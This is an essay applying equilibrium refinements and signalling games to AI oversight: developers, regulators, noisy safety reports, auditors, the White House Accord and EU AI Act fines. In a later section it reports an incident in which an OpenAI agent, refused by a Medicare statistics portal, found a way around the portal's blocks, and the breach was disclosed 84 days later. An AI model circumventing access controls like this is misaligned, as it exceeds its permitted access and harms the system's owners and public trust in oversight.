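In David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982), a player at each information set assigns probabilities to the ways the game could have got there, and its strategy must be optimal given those beliefs. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs where it applies. At an information set that the players never expected to reach, the beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule would give if every action had a small positive probability, as the trembles shrink to zero. Trembles therefore affect what players believe after a surprise, but players don't have to guard against further trembles. In the free inspection game, an overseer that is certain of compliance loses nothing by not inspecting, so every Nash equilibrium is sequential, though only one is perfect.

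These differences depend on exact ties in payoffs. Van Damme reports that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs, and Pimienta and Shen extend the result to quasi-perfect equilibria in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*. Free inspection is one of the exceptions, because the overseer is exactly indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the developer complies.

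Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds the assumption that worse mistakes are much rarer. If one action is worse for a player than another, its probability can be at most ε times that of the better action. Myerson wanted to fix a flaw in perfection: adding an obviously bad option can create new perfect equilibria. Suppose a developer can hold back, release a careful version or release a careless one, and the overseer, which sees only whether there was a release, chooses light or strict conditions. The payoffs follow an example of van Damme's.

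| | Light conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Developer releases a careful version | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Developer releases a careless version | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

If the developer has no careless option, the only perfect equilibrium is a careful release under light conditions. Adding that option makes a second equilibrium perfect, in which the developer holds back and the overseer sets strict conditions, because the overseer may believe that an unexpected release is more likely to be careless than careful. But a careless release is the developer's worst choice whatever the overseer does, so properness makes it the rarer mistake. The overseer then prefers light conditions, and the second equilibrium disappears. Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018) object in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* that properness requires players to assume a very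 specific pattern of trembles that may have little justification. For example, an overseer that expects a laboratory's worst errors to come from haste would have no reason to think them the rarest.

In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), each player allows for the mistakes of others but assumes that it will make none itself from now on. Suppose a developer can do a final safety check itself or hand it to an outside auditor, and gets 1 if the check goes well and 0 if someone botches it. Under Selten's definition, the developer may hand over the check because it thinks it is more likely than the auditor to make a mistake. Under quasi-perfection, it always does the check itself. Neither perfection nor quasi-perfection implies the other, as *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) points out. Jean-François Mertens preferred quasi-perfection, and Blume and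 Meier note a defect in Selten's version in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019): when players move several times, a perfect equilibrium can include a weakly dominated strategy. Still, a company with a record of slips might be wise to hand over the check.

### Where refinements have little effect

Trembles change a prediction only if the equilibrium leaves some action unused. In the audit game's mixed equilibrium, every action has positive probability. If each side occasionally slips, it can adjust its intended probabilities so that the actual ones stay the same, and both sides remain indifferent. Any equilibrium that gives every action positive probability is therefore perfect. It is also proper, because each player's actions all give that player the same expected payoff.

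This also applies to the solver and auditor models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. That paper evaluates its method by the behaviour the models learn instead of by the equilibrium formula, which seems sensible when refinements cannot improve the formula. John Harsanyi gave different support for mixed equilibria in 1973. He proved that in almost all games, slight hidden differences in payoffs, like the differences in developers' costs mentioned earlier, can replace deliberate randomising.

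A strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates does worse, is always trembling-hand perfect, because sufficiently rare mistakes by others cannot make up for the loss from deviating. Suppose a developer chooses between open and minimal reporting while a regulator chooses between light and heavy review, with these invented payoffs.

| | Light review | Heavy review |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports openly | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
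| Developer reports the minimum | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |

Open reporting with light review is a strict equilibrium, and so is minimal reporting with heavy review, although both sides do worse in the second. To leave the worse equilibrium, the developer would have to expect light review with probability above 2/3, or the regulator would have to expect open reporting with probability above 1/2. Vanishing trembles are too small to reach these thresholds, so trembling-hand perfection does not select between the two equilibria. Larger and more persistent noise can favour one of them. Garrido-Merchán notes that players who learn independently from noisy experience tend to end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for players unsure of each other's choice. In this game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is minimal reporting with heavy review.

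Conditions on beliefs add little when a test is noisy. Suppose the overseer is certain that the developer complies. If the false-alarm rate α is zero, an alarm has probability zero, and Nash equilibrium lets the overseer plan any response to it, including ignoring it. Sequential equilibrium requires the overseer to conclude that there was a violation, because nothing else can set off the alarm. If α is 0.1, one compliant release in ten produces an alarm, and Bayes' rule determines the overseer's belief after an alarm. Van Damme explains that a strategy that is optimal at the start of the game is also optimal at every information set that the players reach with positive probability. So if alarms and clean results can both occur after compliance and after a violation, every Nash equilibrium already prescribes a best response to each result.

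Perfection can still remove weakly dominated strategies in such games. The overseer can also still be surprised by an action it sees directly, such as an unexpected public release, however noisy the safety tests are. Conditions on beliefs therefore matter more for decisions to deploy than for decisions to train.

### Trembles when the overseer commits

When the overseer announces its policy first, the prediction depends on what an indifferent developer does. Avenhaus and Okada assumed a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the player that responds breaks ties in favour of the player that committed, while Das and colleagues assumed a weak one, in which it breaks ties against that player.

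Farina, Marchesi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* that, as the trembles in a series of perturbed games vanish, the limit of the games' strong equilibria may not be a strong equilibrium of the original game. The same is true of weak equilibria.

The problem appears in a version of the free inspection game where an unseen violation gives the developer 1, an inspected violation gives it 0, and the overseer's payoffs are unchanged. If the overseer commits to always inspecting, the developer gets 0 whether it complies or violates. In the strong equilibrium it complies, and the overseer gets 0. Suppose instead that the overseer misses one inspection in a thousand. A violation then gives the developer 0.001 on average, so it violates, and it would do so however rare the missed inspections were. In the limit, the overseer always inspects,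 the developer violates and the overseer gets −1. This is not a strong equilibrium of the game without missed inspections, because the overseer could get 0 there.

Weak equilibria can fail because of the responding player's own mistakes. A player that would choose well late in the game has to allow for making a mistake there, so it may choose differently at the start.

Farina and colleagues address this by considering every Stackelberg equilibrium, whatever the rule for ties. A commitment qualifies if it is optimal for the overseer under at least one tie-breaking rule. They prove that limits of these equilibria always belong to the same set. In the example, inspecting with certainty followed by a violation qualifies, since any lower inspection rate would leave the overseer with less than −1. The set also contains inspecting with certainty followed by compliance, but trembles rule that out.

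This gives an actual overseer another reason to keep a margin above the break-even inspection rate. In the example, even certain inspection leaves no margin, so the overseer would need a harsher penalty.

Trembles can also improve the parts of a commitment that should never be used. Farina and colleagues give an example in which two commitments both earn the leader 10 if the follower makes no mistake, but one responds worse to a mistake. Ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium allows either, while the version with trembles selects the better one. A regulator's published policy should likewise include a sensible response to a company's accidental release, even if the policy deters every deliberate one.

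Marchesi and colleagues later defined a quasi-perfect version directly from the properties of the strategies and showed that the earlier method finds only some of the solutions that meet this definition. Under it, the leader and follower each allow for the other's future errors but expect to make none themselves. Their algorithm can find approximate solutions in games with thousands of decision points.

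Computing such equilibria is hard in general. For two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists efficient methods for finding perfect equilibria and adds one for a form of proper equilibrium. Oversight is rarely zero-sum, because a false alarm can hurt both sides. Farina and colleagues prove that, with commitment and partly shared interests, deciding whether the leader can reach a given payoff in some Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games.

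### Interpreting an unexpected move

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that the usual refinements take the wrong approach to sequential games with hidden information, because they have a player prepare for every mistake at every point in the game. A player that sees its opponent make an irrational move knows that the opponent made that particular mistake, but has no reason to suppose that the opponent is also prone to all the others.

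His alternative, observable perfect equilibrium, assumes that the opponent is as rational as possible given what the player has seen. The perturbed game requires only that the observed action have a small positive probability, summed over everything the opponent might privately know. This probability then shrinks to zero as in Selten's definition. The player can wait until it sees a surprising move, work out its response, and repeat the calculation after the next one.

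Ganzfried's example is a tiny poker game. Each player puts in $0.50. The first player receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and bets $0, $1 or $2. The second player sees the bet but not the hand, and calls or folds. In equilibrium, the first player always bets $2 with a winning hand, bets $2 two-thirds of the time with a losing hand, and never bets $1. Because the second player never faces a $1 bet in equilibrium, calling one with any probability between 1/2 and 2/3 is consistent with Nash equilibrium.

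Trembling-hand perfection and quasi-perfection both select the equilibrium in which the second player calls a $1 bet with probability 2/3. If the first player mistakenly bets $1 equally often with either hand, the second player does better by calling than by folding. The second player therefore calls more often, until the probability reaches 2/3 and a $1 bet is as good as a $2 bet for a first player with a winning hand. Observable perfect equilibrium instead selects a probability of 5/9, because it assumes that the first player makes the mistake with whichever hand makes it cheaper, and at 5/9 a $1 bet costs the first player one-ninth of a dollar with either hand.

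A regulator that sees an unexpectedly early release has a similar problem, because it doesn't know whether the system is well tested. Under Ganzfried's approach, the regulator would ask which kind of developer loses less by releasing early. But his existence proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, and his definition requires the player to see the surprising action itself. His approach may suit deployment decisions, but it cannot be applied directly to careless training that the overseer sees only through a noisy test.

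An unexpected move may also be deliberate. Van Damme describes a game in which the first player can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or enter a second stage, where the players must coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 3 and the second player 1, the other gives them 1 and 3, and a failure to coordinate gives both nothing. In one equilibrium, the first player takes the 2 because it expects only 1 from the second stage. This equilibrium is perfect and even proper, because the second player can treat an entry as a slip and still insist on its preferred outcome. But a rational player would give up a guaranteed 2 only if it were aiming for 3, so a second player that reasons this way should accept 1. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. If a developer gives up a safe alternative to release a system, the regulator may likewise do better to ask what the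 developer hopes to gain than to assume an accident.

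## Careful training seen through a noisy safety report

In many cases the developer first trains a system, and the overseer then reads a safety report and either approves or restricts deployment. Suppose the report is either good or bad and is wrong with probability ε however the developer trained the system, so α = ε and d = 1 − ε. The payoffs below are invented, with the developer's listed first.

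| | Overseer approves | Overseer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains carefully | 5, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Developer trains hastily | 6, 0 | 4, 2 |

The developer gains 1 from being hasty, whether or not it is approved, and 2 from approval, whether or not it was careful. The overseer wants to approve careful work and restrict hasty work. If the overseer thinks the work was careful with probability c, its expected payoff is 4c from approving and c + 2(1 − c) from restricting, so it approves when c is above 40%.

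An overseer that saw the training itself would approve a careful system and restrict a hasty one. The developer would get 5 from care and 4 from haste, so it would be careful. If the overseer saw nothing, the developer would do better with haste whatever the overseer did, so the overseer would restrict the system. The developer would then get 4 instead of 5, and the overseer would get 2 instead of 4.

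Economists call the developer's gain from moving first a first-mover advantage. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that it depends on two conditions: the first mover can't take its action back, and the other side reliably learns of it (recounted in Huck and Müller, 1998, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*). A developer can't easily take back a training run after spending the computing budget. The noisy report affects the second condition.

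### Bagwell's theorem

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage in pure-strategy equilibria, where neither side randomises. This holds here even if the report is wrong only 1% of the time, and the proof for this game takes only a few lines.

Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the developer is certain to train carefully. The overseer best-responds to this, so it acts as if it already knows that the work was careful. A bad report still arrives with probability ε, but the overseer dismisses it as a false alarm and approves after either report. But then the developer could train hastily and get 6 instead of 5, so this is not an equilibrium.

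Now suppose the developer is certain to train hastily. The overseer treats any good report as an error and restricts deployment after either report. Training carefully would give the developer a payoff of 3 instead of 4, so it has no reason to change. This is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, whether ε is 0.1 or one in a million.

The same reasoning works with more actions and more kinds of report, as long as any action can produce any report and the second mover has a single best response to each action. In a pure equilibrium, the second mover gives its best response to the first mover's equilibrium action, whatever signal it sees. The first mover can't influence that response, so its action must be the best one against it, as in the game where both sides move simultaneously. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game is still an equilibrium when the second mover sees a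 noisy signal, because it can ignore that signal. The two games therefore have the same pure equilibria.

The argument breaks down when ε is exactly zero. A bad report then never follows careful training, so the overseer can plan to restrict deployment after a bad report at no cost to itself, and this plan keeps the developer careful. With any noise at all, the overseer would sometimes have to carry out the plan against a developer it is sure was careful. It would rather not, and the developer knows this. (An overseer that could bind itself in advance to follow the report would get 3.7 on average at ε = 0.1, and Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, likewise finds that a result denying any value to such commitment fails once evidence is imperfect.)

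The theorem is a bigger problem for training than for deployment. A developer that publicly postpones a release keeps any advantage from moving first, but one that quietly spends three extra months on safety work does not.

### The mixed equilibria

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. They call it the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

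In the developer's game, it works as follows. The developer is careful most of the time but not always, so a bad report tells the overseer something. The overseer always approves after a good report. After a bad one it is indifferent, which requires the probability of careful work to be exactly 40% at that point. If the developer is careful with probability p, this means

3pε = 2(1 − p)(1 − ε), so p = 2(1 − ε)/(2 + ε).

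At ε = 0.1, p is 6/7, or about 86%. The developer must also be indifferent between careful and hasty work. Haste saves it 1 and approval is worth 2, so careful work must raise the chance of approval by 0.5. If the overseer approves after a bad report with probability r, careful work raises that chance by (1 − 2ε)(1 − r). At ε = 0.1, this equals 0.5 when r = 0.375.

The developer's average payoff is 4.875, close to the 5 it would get with perfect observation. The overseer gets about 3.43, compared with 2 in the hasty equilibrium. It would get the same 3.43 by approving every system without reading the report, since it always approves after a good report and is indifferent after a bad one. But developers would then stop being careful.

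In a third equilibrium, the developer is careful only about 7% of the time. The overseer always restricts deployment after a bad report and approves it with probability 0.625 after a good one. The table gives both mixed equilibria for several error rates.

| Error rate ε | Care in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium | Approval after a bad report | Care in the third equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | 49% | 0.7% |
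| 5% | 92.7% | 44% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 72.7% | 17% | 14.3% |

As the report becomes more accurate, the overseer approves more often after a bad report. This can be reasonable because, when developers are nearly always careful, even rare errors account for a good share of bad reports. Above an error rate of 25%, careful work cannot raise the chance of approval by the required 50 percentage points, even if the overseer always approves after a good report and never after a bad one. Both mixed equilibria then disappear, and only the hasty one remains.

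*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with any number of players. For almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise, although a particular pure equilibrium may not.

To determine which equilibrium to expect, Van Damme and Hurkens combined two of John Harsanyi's theories of equilibrium selection, one of them written with Selten, and found that the combination picks the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this principle "unusual" because it rejects a strict equilibrium in favour of a weak one, where players are merely indifferent. They note that common refinements tend to favour the strict equilibrium.

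### When slips are larger than the noise

The hasty equilibrium is strict at any positive error rate, however small. The developer would lose 1 by switching to care, and the overseer, who expects each report with positive probability, would lose 2 by approving after either. Every strict equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, so Selten's condition cannot rule this one out. Without noise it could, because a good report would then occur only when the developer had trained carefully by accident, and the overseer would do better to approve. A plan to restrict after every report would therefore fail the condition. The two mixed equilibria are also perfect, because the players can offset small trembles, as in the audit game.

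The prediction changes if trembles keep a fixed size. Let δ be the probability that the training turns out the opposite of what the developer intended. In the hasty equilibrium, a fraction δ of systems are then careful by accident. After a good report, the probability that the work was careful is

δ(1 − ε) / [δ(1 − ε) + (1 − δ)ε].

The probability that the developer worked carefully, given a good report, exceeds 40% when δ is above 2ε/(3 − ε), which is about 6.9% at ε = 0.1. The overseer then approves after a good report, and the developer gets 4.8 from careful work and 4.2 from hasty work, so it no longer wants to be hasty.

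For a pure equilibrium in which the developer intends to be careful, the overseer must be willing to restrict deployment after a bad report, so slips into haste must be common enough for it to take such a report seriously. The condition is δ > 3ε/(2 + ε), or about 14.3%. When δ is between 6.9% and 14.3%, only the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium remains. The developer then intends to be careful more often to make up for its slips, and 6/7 of systems still turn out careful. At δ = 10%, for instance, it intends to be careful about 95% of the time.

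(These figures assume that the overseer never slips. If it also does the opposite of what it intended with probability δ, the incentive for care weakens, and the careful equilibrium disappears again when δ exceeds 18.75%.)

For small error rates, the two thresholds are roughly 0.67ε and 1.5ε, so the outcome depends on the ratio of slips (δ) to noise (ε). As both shrink towards zero, only the careful equilibrium remains if the noise shrinks faster, but the hasty equilibrium survives if the slips shrink faster. Trembling-hand perfection always falls under the second case, because it holds ε fixed while δ goes to zero.

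Adolph's *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games* (1996) added players' mistakes to Bagwell's noisy signal, and later papers disagree about what she found. Oechssler and Schlag's *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) reports that the mistakes restore commitment. Huck and Müller report that when the noise is small relative to the mistakes, the only pure equilibrium approaches that of the simultaneous-move game, which here would mean haste. The calculation above supports Oechssler and Schlag. If mistakes are much more common than errors in the report, the overseer has reason to believe the report, and the developer has reason to be careful. Huck and Müller probably meant the sequential game, where the second mover sees the first mover's action.

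### Developers who differ

The two thresholds involve different kinds of mistake. The hasty equilibrium can break only if laboratories sometimes take care by accident, while the careful one needs some accidental haste to support it. Accidental haste is easy to imagine, but it is much harder to believe that a laboratory planning to skip its safety work would do that work by mistake 7% of the time.

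But some developers may be careful whatever the overseer does. Suppose 8% are, and the overseer can't tell which. If all the others were hasty, a favourable report would raise the probability of careful work from 8% to about 44%. The overseer would then approve, and the other developers would prefer to be careful too. The hasty equilibrium therefore no longer exists, and the overall probability of careful work rises to 6/7. If the report is wrong only 1% of the time, about one conscientious developer in 150 is enough. The report's accuracy therefore matters after all, because a more accurate report needs fewer conscientious developers before the overseer will act on it.

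Economists describe this as private information on the first mover's side. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, reconsidered Bagwell's result in a model where the second mover is uncertain about the first mover's type as well as its action. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue that if information about the first move has positive value to the second mover, then commitment has positive value to the first mover. They think this value is unlikely to vanish in practice. That seems right for AI oversight, because a regulator is unlikely to be certain how a laboratory trained its latest system before reading the report.

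Private information doesn't always help. Adolph and Wolfstetter revisited the chain store game, in which a monopolist faces one potential competitor after another. In their version, there is a small probability that the monopolist can bind itself at the start to a plan for fighting competitors, and everyone sees a slightly noisy signal of the plan. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. Competitors don't know whether the monopolist is bound, but they know which plan a bound monopolist would choose in equilibrium, so they learn nothing about the plan from the signal. A monopolist that isn't bound announces the same plan, so they can't learn from the signal whether it is bound either.

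Their result rules out random plans, and their two types of monopolist have the same payoffs and differ only in whether they can bind themselves. In the example, the report is valuable because conscientious developers behave differently from the rest. The ability to make promises would not be enough to give it that value.

### Learning and experiments

Players may reach an equilibrium by trial and error instead of by reasoning. Oechssler and Schlag studied several such processes in a game where the first mover's payoffs equal the developer's minus 3. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of imitation and learning, strategies that earn more than average spread. When there is noise, a population that starts close enough to the hasty equilibrium moves towards it, and the range of such starting points doesn't shrink to nothing as the noise approaches zero. Near the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium,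 behaviour can cycle, as it might between a regulator and a laboratory in the audit game.

In another set of models, finite groups of players adjust step by step and occasionally experiment at random. When experiments are rare, the hasty equilibrium prevails in the long run if each group has more than 1/ε members, which is more than 100 for a report that is wrong 1% of the time. There are far fewer than 100 frontier AI developers, and Oechssler and Schlag found the method inconclusive for small groups.

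Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag considered favours the good outcome. If players always switch to the best response to what everyone else is currently doing, then as the noise vanishes, play converges to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium from almost any starting point. They consider this process somewhat unrealistic, since players would have to know exactly how the other population behaves.

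Huck and Müller tested the question on 142 people in Berlin in early 1998. The first mover chose between an action like careful training and one like haste. Careful play earned 4.80 German marks if the second mover responded favourably and 1.60 if not, while haste earned 6.40 and 3.20 in the same two cases. In the noisy versions, the first mover wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip's number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The second mover read the outside, chose a response and then opened the envelope. Players kept their roles and never met the same opponent twice.

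| Noise | Rounds | First movers choosing care, first round | First movers choosing care, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Inexperienced players behaved somewhat as Bagwell's theorem predicts when the noise was large enough to notice, but they became more careful with experience. In the last three rounds of the longest session, the same two people made every hasty choice, and they said they wanted to avoid the lowest payoff. Players without noise did not become more careful over time, which Huck and Müller attributed to boredom with a game that was too easy. The study's published version, from 2000, covers four variants of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

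Huck and Müller could not reject the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium's prediction that first movers are careful with probability 1 − ε in the last round, but 11 or 20 decisions make for a weak test. The second movers fit the equilibrium less well. With 10% noise, they should have responded favourably to a bad signal 37.5% of the time, but they did so in 10 of 84 cases (12%) over all rounds at that noise level. They also rejected a good signal only about 8% of the time across the noisy sessions.

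Second movers mostly acted as if the signal were accurate. First movers learned this, and against such opponents care was worth 4.48 marks on average, compared with 3.52 for haste. The experiment is therefore good evidence that commitment still works in practice when the signal is noisy, and weaker evidence that players randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires. A regulator that follows its test results out of habit would lead developers to take the same care as one that had bound itself to follow them.

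It is less clear that real overseers would behave like this. A developer with a strong reputation can argue that a bad report must be a mistake, but participants in the experiment had no way to make such arguments. After each round, the second movers also learned what the first mover had really done. An AI regulator may never find out whether a system it approved was trained carefully, so its behaviour may stay closer to that of the second movers in the first round than in the tenth.

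Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, used a different kind of noise in experiments with pairs of competing firms. The second firm either saw the first firm's choice perfectly or saw nothing. As theory predicts, the first firm gained more when the second was more likely to see its choice, but its advantage was smaller than predicted. An earlier version (2002) attributes this partly to first firms that did not fully exploit their position, and notes that second firms that saw the first firm's choice tended to produce slightly more than was best for them.

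Whether a report is missing or wrong matters a great deal for Bagwell's theorem. Suppose the overseer in the developer's game sees the training perfectly with probability m and otherwise gets no report. An overseer that expects care approves the system when it gets no report, but restricts it when it sees that the training was hasty. Haste then gives the developer an average payoff of 6 − 2m, so the developer is careful whenever m is above one half. Careful training can therefore be supported in a pure equilibrium when an accurate report fails to arrive 40% of the time, but not when a report always arrives and is wrong 1% of the time. This holds only if the developer cannot influence whether the report arrives, since a hasty developer would prefer it to go missing.

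### Costly reading and quantal response

Even a perfect report may take work to read. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games a small cost of observing the first mover's action leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the action were invisible. These games include standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A player sure of what it will find won't bother to look, and a first mover that expects nobody to look has no reason to restrain itself.

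In the developer's game, this result applies fully only to pure strategies. If the overseer can pay c to learn exactly how the developer trained, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the developer is careful with probability 1 − c/2 and the overseer pays to check half the time and otherwise approves without checking. With c = 0.1, 95% of systems are trained carefully. The developer gets 5 from care and the same on average from haste, which has an even chance of approval. In models of quantity and price competition, firms usually choose from a continuous range, and the first mover often has a single best choice against any behaviour by the second. It then has no reason to randomise, which may explain why a similar equilibrium doesn't preserve the value of commitment in those models.

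Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. One way to model this is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each side takes the other's errors into account. Unlike Selten's trembles, these errors are rarer the more they hurt the player who makes them, and their probability doesn't have to shrink to zero.

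In the most common version, the probability that a player chooses an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. At λ = 0, players choose at random. At λ = 2, a player choosing between two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 1 takes the better one about 88% of the time.

With the noisy report at ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, there is only one equilibrium, in which the developer is careful about 69% of the time. There is no hasty equilibrium because developers would choose care by mistake up to 12% of the time, well above the 6.9% at which the overseer starts to believe good reports. At λ = 5 there is an equilibrium with 82% care, and this figure approaches 6/7 as λ grows. But there is also a second, almost entirely hasty equilibrium, because Bagwell's argument applies again when players rarely make mistakes. The prediction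 is therefore clearer when players are moderately imprecise than when they are almost perfectly rational.

This also fits the experiments better than exact equilibrium does, because some second movers misread or rejected the signal throughout. Applying it to a real regulator would require an estimate of λ, and the choices of economics students playing for a few marks are a poor guide to that value.

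### Judging a developer by its record

An overseer may also judge a new system by the developer's earlier ones. Suppose the developer can commit to training carefully with a fixed probability, and the overseer knows this probability but gets no report on the current system. If the overseer approves when indifferent, it will approve whenever the probability is at least 40%. The developer would therefore choose exactly 40% and get 5.6 on average, more than the 5 it would get by always training carefully, while the overseer would get only 1.6.

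In practice, the overseer would see a finite record instead of the probability. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) analysed first movers whose random policy others must estimate from a limited number of past actions. They proved that in most games that aren't zero-sum, a mixed policy that is optimal under exact observation stops being optimal with even a tiny amount of uncertainty. The first mover should shift its policy slightly away from the point where the other side would change its response. As the record grows, this adjusted policy gives close to the payoff available under exact observation, and the first mover can gain only a limited amount by misleading the other side about its policy.

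Suppose a developer has trained 20 earlier systems. The overseer learns accurately how each was trained and approves the next system if at least 8 were trained carefully. A developer that is careful 40% of the time has a 42% chance of having fewer than 8 careful systems, and its average payoff drops to about 4.77. Its best policy is now to be careful about 60% of the time, which gives it 5.36 and raises the overseer's payoff to about 2.4. In this example, imperfect observation makes the developer more careful because it needs a margin against bad luck. With a much longer record, it could reduce that margin and move back towards 40%.

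## Outside auditors and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of voluntary safety commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

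CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that a White House statement of 3 December later gave the deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

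According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. It also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, as the economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. So the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that this lets companies "define what counts as safety".

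In the audit game, a developer that is certain to face an audit complies if g < F(d − α). If the penalty F is zero, no test is accurate enough to meet that condition.

### Fines and late reports

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

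For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion (an invented figure), the largest possible fine is €600 million. If the Commission is certain to evaluate the provider's model with the fair test from the audit game (d = 0.6, α = 0.1), that fine deters any shortcut worth less than €300 million. Refusing access is easier to deter because the Commission sees the refusal directly and doesn't need a test that could be wrong, so the fine deters any refusal worth less than the full €600 million. The condition about intent or negligence protects providers that break the rules despite taking proper care, but it also lowers the effective detection rate because the Commission has one more thing to prove.

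An overseer also can't fine a developer until it learns of the violation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing whether its models could answer questions about public spending on medicines, and when the portal refused a request, the agent found a way around its blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI noticed in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It sent the news by email to a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and its investigators are looking into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The agent saw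 aggregate statistics and internal file names but, by OpenAI's account, no patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI did not discover the breach until August, and nobody else knew of it until a few weeks later. The company said it spent those weeks "validating and investigating the facts". A legal deadline for reporting an incident, say 15 days after the developer discovers it, could have shortened only the delay after discovery. An outside auditor with access to the agents' logs might have found the breach sooner, but under the Accord that auditor would report to OpenAI's board, not to Canberra.

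The government therefore depended on the developer to report the breach. Suppose the embarrassment of reporting a breach does a developer 2 units of harm, and being caught concealing one does it 10 (these numbers are also invented). Reporting is then better for the developer only if outsiders have more than a 20% chance of discovering a concealed breach. OpenAI reported a breach that the government had missed for nearly three months, so it either thought discovery was fairly likely or had other reasons to report.

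### Paying the auditor

In the audit game, the overseer ran the test itself. An outside auditor is a third player with its own costs, and whoever pays the auditor needs a way to reward good work.

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which a government pays private auditors but can't tell good ones from bad ones. A good auditor spends more on tools and staff, so it loses 1 before any payment, and it detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6. A bad auditor breaks even and detects nothing. Companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. Each company sees how good its auditor is before choosing, so it can do the safety work always, never, or only when the auditor is good.

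The government can pay an auditor for each violation it catches. The preprint of *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) calls this payment a bounty, and the published version calls it an adversarial incentive. The government can instead pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss a violation, which both versions call a vigilant incentive. The table shows an auditor's average profit when the payment is 1.2, the value used in most of the paper's results.

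| Companies are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, bad auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
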